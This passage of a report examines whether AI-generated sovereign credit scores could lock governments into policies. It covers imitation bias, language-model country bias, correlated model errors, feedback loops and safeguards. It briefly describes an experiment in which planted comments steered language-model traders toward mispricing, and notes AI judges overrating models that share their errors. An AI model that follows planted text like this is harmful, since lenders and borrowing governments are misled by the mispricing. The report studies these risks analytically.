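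Burke and colleagues estimate that borrowing costs for the G20 would rise by up to 30 basis points. If that rise corresponds to the 2.8-notch downgrade, each notch adds about 11 basis points, compared with the 50 that Afonso and colleagues found in the euro area. The forecast cost of a downgrade therefore depends heavily on which historical relationship between ratings and interest rates the researchers use.

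The 2026 study also includes grades for countries that no agency rates. These could help investors who know nothing else about a country, but they apply an agency's rating habits to governments whose officials have never met its analysts and would have no committee to appeal to.

Some of the same researchers want agencies to reward adaptation. The Oxford Martin School opinion piece *It's time for ‘adaptation smart’ credit ratings that account for climate change* argues that this would encourage governments to invest in it. A model that only imitates past grades could discourage that investment. When a government borrows to build a sea wall, its debt rises at once, but the benefit, preventing a flood, comes decades later. Unless researchers add that benefit to the figures, the model will predict a lower grade for the government because of the debt.

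### Why an imitation keeps the agency's bias

A machine-learning model trained to match an agency's past grades reproduces any bias in them, as a regression fitted to those grades does. If the bias is against one region, removing the region's name from the data may not help, because income per head or a governance score can identify much the same countries. The usual accuracy test will not reveal the bias, because the grades kept out of training for the test come from the same agency and contain the same bias.

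Fitch's grades could have this problem. In their master's thesis, *Forecasting Sovereign Credit Ratings With Machine Learning*, Lorentzen and Grønager (2025) trained models to predict them. The most useful predictors included institutional quality and a country's size and wealth, which are also central to the dispute over African ratings.

A model that imitates past ratings can remove other kinds of error. If a committee was unusually harsh to one government in one year, the model averages that decision with the grades of similar countries, so it has little effect on the model's score. Kapstein and colleagues relied on this when they used machine learning to look for bias. But averaging also discards an analyst's judgments about things missing from the figures, such as a suspicion that Senegal was hiding debt.

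Published accuracy figures can also overstate how well these models predict ratings. Researchers often hold back a random part of the data for testing. If the training data include Ardonia's grades for 2018 and 2020, predicting its grade for 2019 is easy, because ratings seldom change. Lorentzen and Grønager found that this method significantly inflates accuracy. When they instead trained their models only on earlier years and tested them on later ones, the machine-learning models beat a conventional regression, but none beat a forecast that every rating would stay the same.

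Company ratings change just as rarely. In the data on American firms used in *Forecasting Credit Ratings* (Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren, 2024), 93.4% of ratings did not change, so a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would be highly accurate but never warn of a change. Drinkall and colleagues therefore balanced the data between changed and unchanged ratings. The language models of the time did worse than XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The language models handled text well but numbers badly. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

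### Predicting the price of default insurance

A model trained on market prices learns from investors' behaviour rather than the agencies' habits. Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2026), in *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics and Risk*, predict the daily price of five-year credit default swaps (CDS) for 42 countries. A CDS is insurance against default. Its buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller pays out if the government defaults within the five years.

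The researchers, from the research arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, start with two global figures, the interest rate on two-year US government bonds and the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in American shares. They add six measures drawn from each country's newspapers and broadcasters. These track how often local media mention, for example, uncertainty about economic policy or trade, and how negatively they cover the economy, political tensions and war.

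The researchers trained the models on data up to 2021 and then moved forward to July 2025. To keep the test realistic, they used only what a forecaster would have known at each date. They left a 28-day gap between training and test data because they had smoothed every series over 28 days, and the two sets would otherwise have overlapped.

Errors here are in standard deviations of each country's own premium, so a forecast that always gave the country's average would be off by about 1. The best model, a variant of the random forest, had a typical error of 0.98 with the two global figures alone and 0.80 with news added. Adding news to an ordinary linear regression reduced its error only from 1.09 to 1.03. News therefore helps, mostly in models that allow its effect to vary with other conditions. But even the best model's squared error is only about a third lower than that of the average forecast.

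The inputs leave out the country's latest premium, which changes little from one day to the next after smoothing. Ortiz and colleagues report that the two global figures beat a simple model of past premiums. However, their test is better evidence of which news matters than of how well a trader could predict tomorrow's price.

To find what drives the predictions, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose high US interest rates alone would raise Ardonia's predicted premium by 0.4, bad political news alone would raise it by 0.1, and the two together would raise it by 0.9. If we add interest rates first, they account for 0.4 and the news accounts for the remaining 0.5. If we add the news first, it accounts for 0.1 and interest rates account for the remaining 0.8. Each factor's Shapley value is its average across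 the two orders, which is 0.6 for interest rates and 0.3 for news. Shapley values describe what the model relies on, which may differ from what causes actual risk.

US interest rates and global volatility mattered most, and a government can do little about either. Domestic sentiment explained much of the difference between countries, and geopolitical news mattered mainly when global conditions were already tight. If lenders used such a model, a country's score could worsen because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Kaminsky and Schmukler similarly found that a neighbour's downgrade could raise a country's spread.

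The news measures could influence policy more directly. A government that proposes an unpopular tax reform may face weeks of hostile coverage, and the index of political tensions would rise long before the reform affected the budget. Lenders who acted on the score would also change the prices later used to train the model, a problem called performative prediction.

*Sovereign credit risk modeling using machine learning*, an article in the *Journal of Credit Risk*, uses XGBoost and finds that risks in a country's private sector contribute significantly to the government's credit risk. Environmental and social risks also matter, but their effects are nonlinear and vary by country. The article warns policymakers against using the same approach everywhere to move to a sustainable economy. A scoring rule that raised every country's score equally for the same green policy would therefore be wrong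 for some of them.

Predicting defaults would be the fairest test of any score, since whether a government defaulted doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But Loussouarn and Vasse counted only 51 defaults by rated governments in 34 years. A flexible model can easily memorise so few cases without learning anything that helps predict the next one.

### Language models as judges of countries

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked several language models to grade governments' creditworthiness and checked whether the grades are accurate, stable and fair. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models and credit risk, a field that works with texts such as analyst reports and company disclosures. A student thesis by Martino comes closer, using five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, to produce daily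 scores of environmental, social and governance sentiment for European countries. These scores measure sentiment in the news rather than a government's ability to repay.

The available evidence therefore comes from related tasks. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026), a paper from the IMF, compares the answers of several GPT models with those of IMF economists. The models read the Fund's yearly reports on member countries and rated how well each report covered the links between the financial sector and the economy. For the 2024 reports, the more advanced models matched the economists on 71–75% of ratings and 76–81% of yes-or-no questions.

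The models' ratings were higher than the economists' and closer together. If models graded governments the same way, weak borrowers would look better than they should and strong ones would stand out less. The models also reported 81–88% confidence, somewhat more than their record justified. Adding examples of good and bad reports to the prompt improved accuracy significantly, so two lenders could get different scores from the same model if their prompts differed.

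When Ganum and Atashbar repeated a test with the same model, prompt and settings, 93% of the yes-or-no answers agreed but only 83% of the ratings did. If a sovereign score varied this much, rerunning the program could move a country below investment grade. Lenders could reduce the variation by averaging many runs, but this would not correct the optimistic bias.

#### Favour towards some countries

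Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked an American model, ChatGPT 4.1, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, to forecast the share prices and earnings of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, six months ahead. ChatGPT was more optimistic about these companies than DeepSeek, although investors traditionally favour companies from their own country. Its price forecasts were higher by 12.5% of the average share price, and its earnings forecasts by 68% of average earnings. It was also less accurate on both.

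Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to news that ChatGPT lacked. ChatGPT was most optimistic about companies whose bad news the American media had not covered. The gap was smaller for companies also listed in the United States, by about 30% for prices and 55% for earnings. It disappeared when the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt. DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, presumably because its training data already included the news. ChatGPT's forecasts were also similar to DeepSeek's for American companies and for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so the names alone don't explain the gap.

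When American media had missed good news instead, ChatGPT was too pessimistic. So nobody could predict whether a model's score for a given country would be too favourable or too harsh without knowing what the training data left out. A government with little coverage in English might get a better score than it deserved one year and a worse one the next.

If countries resemble companies in this respect, lenders could fix the problem by adding local news to the prompt, which costs far less than retraining a model. This depends on the news being honest, since a government that controls its newspapers would be able to influence its own assessment.

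Cao and colleagues measured the difference between two models, so their measurement would miss any prejudice the two share. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) provides some evidence of shared prejudice. It tested 22 language models on whether financial claims were true, and varied each claim's setting. Settings in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region generally made the models' judgements more negative, while American settings made them more positive. The size of the bias also depended on the kind of investor in the scenario. Judging whether a claim is true is a narrower task than judging a country's creditworthiness, but a model that judges the same claim more negatively in an Asian setting could also discount an Asian finance minister's promise.

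These biases may already affect human analysts. After ChatGPT's release, American analysts became modestly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts in China, mostly where the gaps in news coverage were largest. Cao and colleagues caution that they can't show AI caused the change.

### When many lenders use similar models

Suppose five foreign banks are considering a loan to Ardonia, and each uses a model that wrongly rejects one sound borrower in ten. If Ardonia is a sound borrower and the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five banks reject it is 1 in 100,000. If the banks all use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10, because Ardonia can't get an independent second opinion from another bank. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so no bank would notice a difference in its own results.

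Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with first formalising the concern, in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than a mix of noisier but independent judgements.

Using several copies of a model helps very little. If N forecasters make errors whose average correlation is ρ, they are worth

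N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model that answered 50 forecasting questions. Ten such copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth no more than 1.5. A market in which ten copies traded with one another got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone.

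Banks could choose models from different companies instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

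Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys or misleading questions, which would affect any good model. In country risk, official accounts that leave out debts are the equivalent of misleading questions.

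Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of them must have been weak applicants whom the models rated low, as employers would want, but a mistake shared by the models would also leave a good applicant with no interviews.

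The effect on excluded countries is the strongest concern for governments, but monoculture doesn't necessarily reduce total lending. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that applicants can be better off on average when employers use one model, because employers still fill their vacancies and applicants with several offers can choose among them. Lenders with money to invest would likewise find other borrowers, but Ardonia would still be excluded.

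Banks could also deliberately use different models without making worse predictions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. However, this disagreement also means that the score of a government close to a threshold may depend on an arbitrary choice between models that are equally good on average.

Having a second AI check the first is a limited safeguard because the two can make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. A bank that wants an independent check needs to compare the scores with real outcomes or ask a person with different information to review them.

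### Who signs a rating

As far as the large agencies have disclosed, the credit business uses AI mainly as an assistant. In June 2026, S&P Global launched Credit Memo Builder, which drafts credit assessments for clients from company accounts, news, and S&P's own ratings and research (S&P Global, 2026). The tool doesn't produce ratings, but a bank that uses it to form its own view starts partly from S&P's. If three banks approve a loan based on these memos, they may be repeating the same opinion.

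Committees still decide the ratings, and S&P Global Ratings requires the analysts on them to disclose any conflict of interest. It is less clear how much of the work that reaches a committee comes from AI. S&P Global advertised a job (*Generative AI Monitoring Analyst, Compliance & Control*) monitoring how the ratings business uses AI tools as it "expands its use" of them. Company-wide guidelines adopted in 2024, listed in S&P Global's *Responsible products and marketing*, call for human review "as appropriate" but don't specify what a reviewer must check in a sovereign rating.

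Moody's promises in its AI principles to keep commercial information separate from analysis in the ratings process. Without this separation, an AI tool with access to all the company's files could reveal to an analyst how much a government pays in fees. Like S&P's statements, the principles do not specify how much AI contributes to a sovereign rating.

The committee members who sign off on a grade are responsible for it, but they may not have reached it independently. An analyst might use AI only to translate a budget, or might let it propose the score for a country's institutions, where judgement matters most. To measure the proposal's influence, an agency could have two committees rate the same country, one with the AI's draft and one without it. None of the three agencies has published such a test.

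The European regulator ESMA's *Guidelines on Internal Controls* (2026) cover rating agencies and the companies that run financial benchmarks, and have applied since 1 October 2026. According to RegAlert's *Final report on guidelines on internal controls* (2025), they include new expectations for how firms govern AI, in proportion to each firm's size and complexity. A&O Shearman's *Official translations of ESMA guidelines on internal controls* (2026) notes that they replace guidance that covered only rating agencies. The guidelines don't cover a bank or fund that builds a country score for its own use, because it is neither a rating agency nor a benchmark company.

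## Arguments on whether AI scores could lock governments in

Nobody appears to have documented a government giving up a policy because of an AI-generated score, so arguments about whether such scores could lock governments in rely on the record of credit ratings and on tests of AI in other tasks. Lock-in requires a shared score, a heavy penalty for a government that defies it alone, a lighter penalty when others defy it too, and no effective way to appeal. Credit ratings already partly meet some of these conditions, and AI could make each one easier or harder to meet.

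| Condition | Credit ratings | AI-generated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shared score | Three agencies issue most ratings and seldom disagree by much | Many possible scores, perhaps built on a few models |
| High cost of departing alone | Capital rules, fund mandates and indices act on some grades | No place in capital rules so far, but automated traders could react within minutes |
| Cost falls when others depart | Possibly, as in the debt suspension of 2020 | Depends on what the model learns from new cases |
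| No effective appeal | Closed committees, which can keep a grade after correcting an error | Reasons are hard to contest, but the scorer can rerun the model |

### Many products, few models

A base model is a large AI model that one company trains and others build into their own products. Suppose Ardonia's lenders include a bank that bought a country-risk tool, a fund that built its own and an insurer whose analysts use a chatbot. If all three run on the same base model, the lenders are in effect relying on a single opinion of Ardonia. Using models from different companies would help less than it seems, because Kim and colleagues found that those models also make many of the same mistakes.

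*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained and compared what was left. This leftover behaviour was more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether or not the same company had made both. Averaging more models reduced the variance of the leftover behaviour only to about half that of a single model. By the formula given earlier for correlated forecasters, even an unlimited number of such models would reduce variance only about as much as two independent ones.

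The result is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs. The leftover behaviour also includes reactions to trends and volatility that any competent trader might share, and Ross and colleagues accept that some of it may be well reasoned. Grading a country is also a different task from trading.

The strongest argument against lock-in is that AI makes rival scores cheap to produce. A rating agency needs analysts for every country it covers, while a small research group with an open-source model could score them all. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites the wide availability of open-source models as one reason the AI market might become less concentrated. Language models also don't always act alike. In simulations by the ECB, a simpler trial-and-error algorithm coordinated closely but was prone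 to something like a bank run. Language models produced such runs less often, and their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. Models may therefore interpret the same figures similarly but still differ in when they withdraw money.

A rival score helps Ardonia only if lenders use it. Daniel Cash argues in allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Rating Agency Could Change the Rules of the Game* that investors prefer a few strong signals to many competing views, and the slow progress of the European agency Scope supports this. But governments already face three agencies that mostly agree, so AI would have to concentrate opinion a great deal to leave them worse off. The greater danger may be that lenders fail to notice the concentration, because fewer people know which base model a bank's software uses than know which funds rely on Moody's.

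### Warnings from financial authorities

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has pressed them to look for this kind of hidden dependence. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests counting how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model. A similar count for country-risk tools would directly test whether governments face a shared score.

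The FSB warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike. The Bank of England wrote in 2025 that if many banks build on the same open-source component and it contains an unknown error, they will all misjudge the same risk and misprice credit together. The Bank compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis.

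The FSB's 2025 report found little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes. It surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions, and only a few collected any data on the subject. The report offers only indirect indicators, because nobody yet has a direct measure of how AI models interact in markets.

Central banks have since begun experimenting. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing for herding among AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also a partner in BIS's *Project Logos*, which simulates a market whose portfolio managers are language models. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous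 AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

These authorities' warnings are about banks and markets, not governments that might drop a policy to protect a score. They give some support to the idea of a shared score and to the fear of fast, simultaneous selling. They provide no evidence on whether the cost of a policy falls as more governments adopt it or whether a government could get its score corrected.

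### Faster penalties without a rule behind them

Rating agencies and index funds take weeks or months to act, but an automated fund could read a budget speech, lower the country's score and sell its bonds before the speech ended. Writing for the IMF in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) says that some AI-based funds already rebalance much faster than traditional ones. He suggests that future market crashes may come from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. In DevelopmentAid's *The Pros and Cons of using artificial intelligence to assess debt risks*, the finance executive Douglas Luke warns that real-time monitoring of governments could set off self-fulfilling crises.

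A fast reaction by lenders to an AI score costs a government with long-dated debt very little unless it lasts. If automated selling adds two percentage points to Ardonia's interest rate for one month, the $500 million of bonds it sells that month will cost an extra $10 million a year. If the higher rate lasts all year and Ardonia sells the same amount every month, the extra cost rises to $120 million a year. How long lenders believe the score therefore matters far more than how fast they react to it, except for a government that has to replace short-term bills that week. A sudden fall in bond prices can also frighten ministers into retreat, as in 2022, when Britain's government dropped most of its tax cuts within four weeks without any AI score being involved.

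Ratings also have legal force that AI scores lack. A lower score from a language model doesn't raise a bank's capital requirement unless a regulator writes that score into the rules. Lenders could still penalize a government for a low score without any rule, as banks did when they began to treat the money-laundering grey list as a warning.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose out to competitors that let AI decide, because AI will be faster and cheaper. This is a reason to expect lenders to hand more decisions to AI, since a bank that takes a week to debate each country score may lose business to one that takes a minute. But competition also rewards a lender who notices that Ardonia's score is too low, since that lender can buy Ardonia's bonds at a discount and profit when the country pays its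 debts.

A second experiment by Ross and colleagues tests whether AI traders would correct a wrong price. They simulated a market for one asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models, which could see a figure for the asset's true value. As the share of language models grew, the price followed that value more closely. The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the figure was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, and the three models tested traded in the right direction only 42% to 68% of the time.

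The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the error may come from the models following that instruction. But sovereign bonds could be harder to price correctly, because nobody can show traders the true value of Ardonia's debt. If a widely used score is too low, lenders may find out only after the country has made its payments in full for years.

### Learning from governments that depart together

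If twenty governments adopt a policy that a model penalises and all keep paying their debts, retraining the model should reduce the penalty, so governments could escape lock-in by acting together. If the model kept penalising the policy however many governments adopted it, acting together would not reduce the penalty, even if the penalty was a mistake.

A language model may adapt to a new policy norm faster than a model fitted only to past defaults, because its developer can add recent research or local news to the prompt without waiting to see whether a ten-year bond is repaid. But the language model was also trained on decades of older commentary, much of which may treat the newly accepted policy as reckless. If analysts now use the model to write their reports, the next version will be trained on those reports too.

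Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this kind of loop. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes independent observations and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice. The AI then learns from the result and passes it back to them. The group settles on a false value if

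(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. At or below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 lenders, both kinds of trust need to be only slightly above 0.1 for the error to become permanent.

This low threshold applies only if nobody ever notices the loop and allows for it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI gains independently of people both work against lock-in. Countries provide plenty of such checks, since in the short run tax receipts and missed payments don't depend on what lenders believe. The researchers' real-world evidence is about chatbot users, whose messages became less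 varied after new versions of GPT came out, although in some cases variety increased over time.

### Contesting a model and contesting a committee

A government that objects to a credit rating can meet the analysts, but it may not know that an AI score exists if a bank produces the score for its own use. Even if it knows, it may not get a usable explanation. In a 2024 Bank of England survey, about half of the responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, so a lender may be unable to say why Ardonia's score fell. Muhammad Afnan Alam, a public finance manager quoted by DevelopmentAid, fears that developing countries will have few ways to challenge such scores. He adds that models built on Western ideas of prudence may give countries lower scores for following other development strategies.

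Human rating committees are a low standard for AI to meet, though, because they are secretive and hard to challenge. Cash describes five to ten analysts who meet in private, keep their votes and disagreements confidential, and offer no meaningful appeal. In 2011 even the US Treasury could not get S&P to reverse its downgrade, although S&P did change its projection.

A scorer can rerun a model without reference to its earlier score, whereas a committee that has announced a grade can't forget it. If Ardonia shows that its debt is 90% of GDP and not 100%, the scorer can change that one figure, keep everything else the same and see how far the score moves. With a language model, the scorer would have to compare averages over many runs, because the score can vary from run to run.

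Rerunning the model can correct factual errors about a country, but it won't help if the model has learned a wrong lesson from the past, such as that all large benefit schemes end badly. The model will then give the same low score even when the figures are accurate. Unlimited reruns would also let a government try hundreds of wordings of its budget and publish the one that scores best.

### An income scheme with no close precedent

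Suppose Ardonia starts paying every adult a monthly income. The scheme costs 6% of GDP, and the government raises taxes by the same amount, so the deficit doesn't change. Its lenders use a model trained on 40 years of data, which include 40 large increases in benefits. Ten of the 40 governments that made these increases (25%) defaulted within five years, compared with 5% of similar governments that did not raise benefits. However, 36 of the 40 had borrowed the money, including all ten that defaulted, and only four had raised taxes to pay for the benefits.

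The model may be unable to use this difference. Developers often set a minimum number of cases for each group to keep a model from relying on too few examples. If the minimum is five, the model can't treat the four tax-funded schemes separately, and it gives Ardonia the 25% risk of the whole group. Even without the minimum, four successes would be weak evidence of a lower risk, because if the true risk were 25%, all four governments would still avoid default about 32% of the time.

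An extra 20 percentage points of default risk over five years is about four points a year, so lenders who expect to lose half their money in a default would ask for about two points more interest. The extra interest would cost Ardonia $120 million in the first year and $960 million a year after eight years, when it has replaced all its old debt. That is 2% of GDP, or a third of the cost of the scheme. The rise in interest could also make Ardonia insolvent, as in the earlier debt example, and so help cause the default that the model predicted.

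The model might still be right. New taxes often raise less than governments expect, and a country that has just raised taxes by 6% of GDP has less room to raise them again in a crisis. The payments would also be hard to cut in a recession, and Barta and Johnston think agencies penalise entitlements for this reason. A human committee would have the same doubts, but it could ask to see the tax law and the first year's receipts and give them more weight than the old cases. A language model could read those documents too, but the Bank of England cautions that AI models may have particular difficulty with historically unprecedented situations.

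Ardonia could ask its lenders to rerun the model as if the government had borrowed the money. If the score stayed the same, the model would not be accounting for how the government pays for the scheme, a flaw Ardonia could point out. An unchanged score would not prove that the scheme was safe.

Better evidence would have to come from other countries. If Ardonia alone adopts the scheme and its true risk of default over five years is 25%, it has a 75% chance of avoiding default, so its success would persuade few people. If ten governments adopt the scheme and their risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid default is less than 6%. If none of them defaulted, that would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. But collecting this evidence would take five years, and by then Ardonia would be paying about $600 million a year in extra interest.

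### How long lock-in could last

Some writers on AI use "lock-in" for something far more permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) applies the term to events that sharply reduce the uncertainty about some important feature of humanity's long-term future. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that an institution with AGI could store its goals without error, run itself with AI workers, and check their decisions against fresh copies of the original system. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up and defend such an institution, it could last for millions of years. The paper says this would be feasible but doesn't claim it is likely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers it fairly likely that AGI-enforced institutions, or other events with extremely persistent effects,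 will come about within our lifetimes.

No army enforces a country score, and lenders can abandon it when it loses them money. The closest parallel to lock-in by force is a model that its developer stops updating. Investors value stable ratings, so a company might freeze its model to make a score from 2040 mean the same as one from 2030. The frozen model would keep scoring countries by the older view of good policy, however many succeeded by departing from it.

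Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no dominant institution. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and a state lived mainly on taxes from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to voters. Such a government might also be less willing to accept a low score for the sake of a popular benefit. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

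Qiu and colleagues study beliefs, *AGI and Lock-in* is about institutions powerful enough to defend themselves, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about the economy, culture and the state as a whole. None of the three focuses on scores given to governments. Cash and the practitioners in DevelopmentAid's article do write about such scores, but they offer untested professional opinions.

### Safeguards

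Lock-in needs all four conditions, so a safeguard that reliably removed one of them would be enough.

| Safeguard | Condition it would weaken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI scores out of laws, mandates and index rules | High cost of departing alone | Lenders may follow a score voluntarily |
| Several independent models | Shared score | Models from different companies share errors |
| Published inputs | No appeal; also shared score, if outsiders build rivals | Governments can tailor their figures to the score |
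| Right of reply | No appeal | Corrects facts more easily than wrong lessons |
| AI audits of rating committees | No appeal, for human ratings | The auditing model may share the committee's bias |

Keeping AI scores out of the rules is probably the easiest of these options, because lawmakers would have nothing to repeal. But regulators may come to want the scores, since American regulators still needed another outside score after they removed private ratings from bank capital rules.

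Regulators might also want to approve certain models as reliable, which could make lenders more alike. Adrian warns against policies that implicitly favour a small set of approved AI providers. SUERF's policy note *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* lists model uniformity and speed among the features of AI that could amplify financial risk. It recommends competition and consumer protection policies alongside changes to financial supervision. For country scores, a regulator could ask lenders to show that their models make different mistakes.

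Publishing a model's inputs would let a government find wrong figures and let researchers build competing scores from the same data. It would also show governments what to manipulate, as *Doing Business* did.

A right of reply is useful only if the reply comes before lenders act, which is impossible if the score changes every minute. The EU already requires agencies to publish sovereign ratings when its markets are closed, and a similar rule could make AI scorers wait a few days after notifying a government, though lenders would then get news later. Scores that banks produce for their own use would need a separate law. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI, including explainability and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). FSB decisions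 aren't binding, and a bank could satisfy its supervisor that a score is explainable without having to give Ardonia the explanation.

AI could also make human ratings, the scores that currently have legal force, easier to contest. Cash proposes that the new African agency publish transcripts of its committee meetings within 30 days, add outside specialists with recorded votes, and use AI to look for regional bias or inconsistent use of its methods. Cash concedes that openness could expose committee members to political pressure. An auditing model trained on the same past ratings might also fail to detect their flaws.

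None of the five safeguards gets governments to go against the AI scores together. A joint income scheme would be much harder to arrange than the G20's debt suspension, because each government would have to commit to new taxes and spending before anyone knew whether the policy worked. If the model's warning turned out to be right, they could all be in trouble at once.
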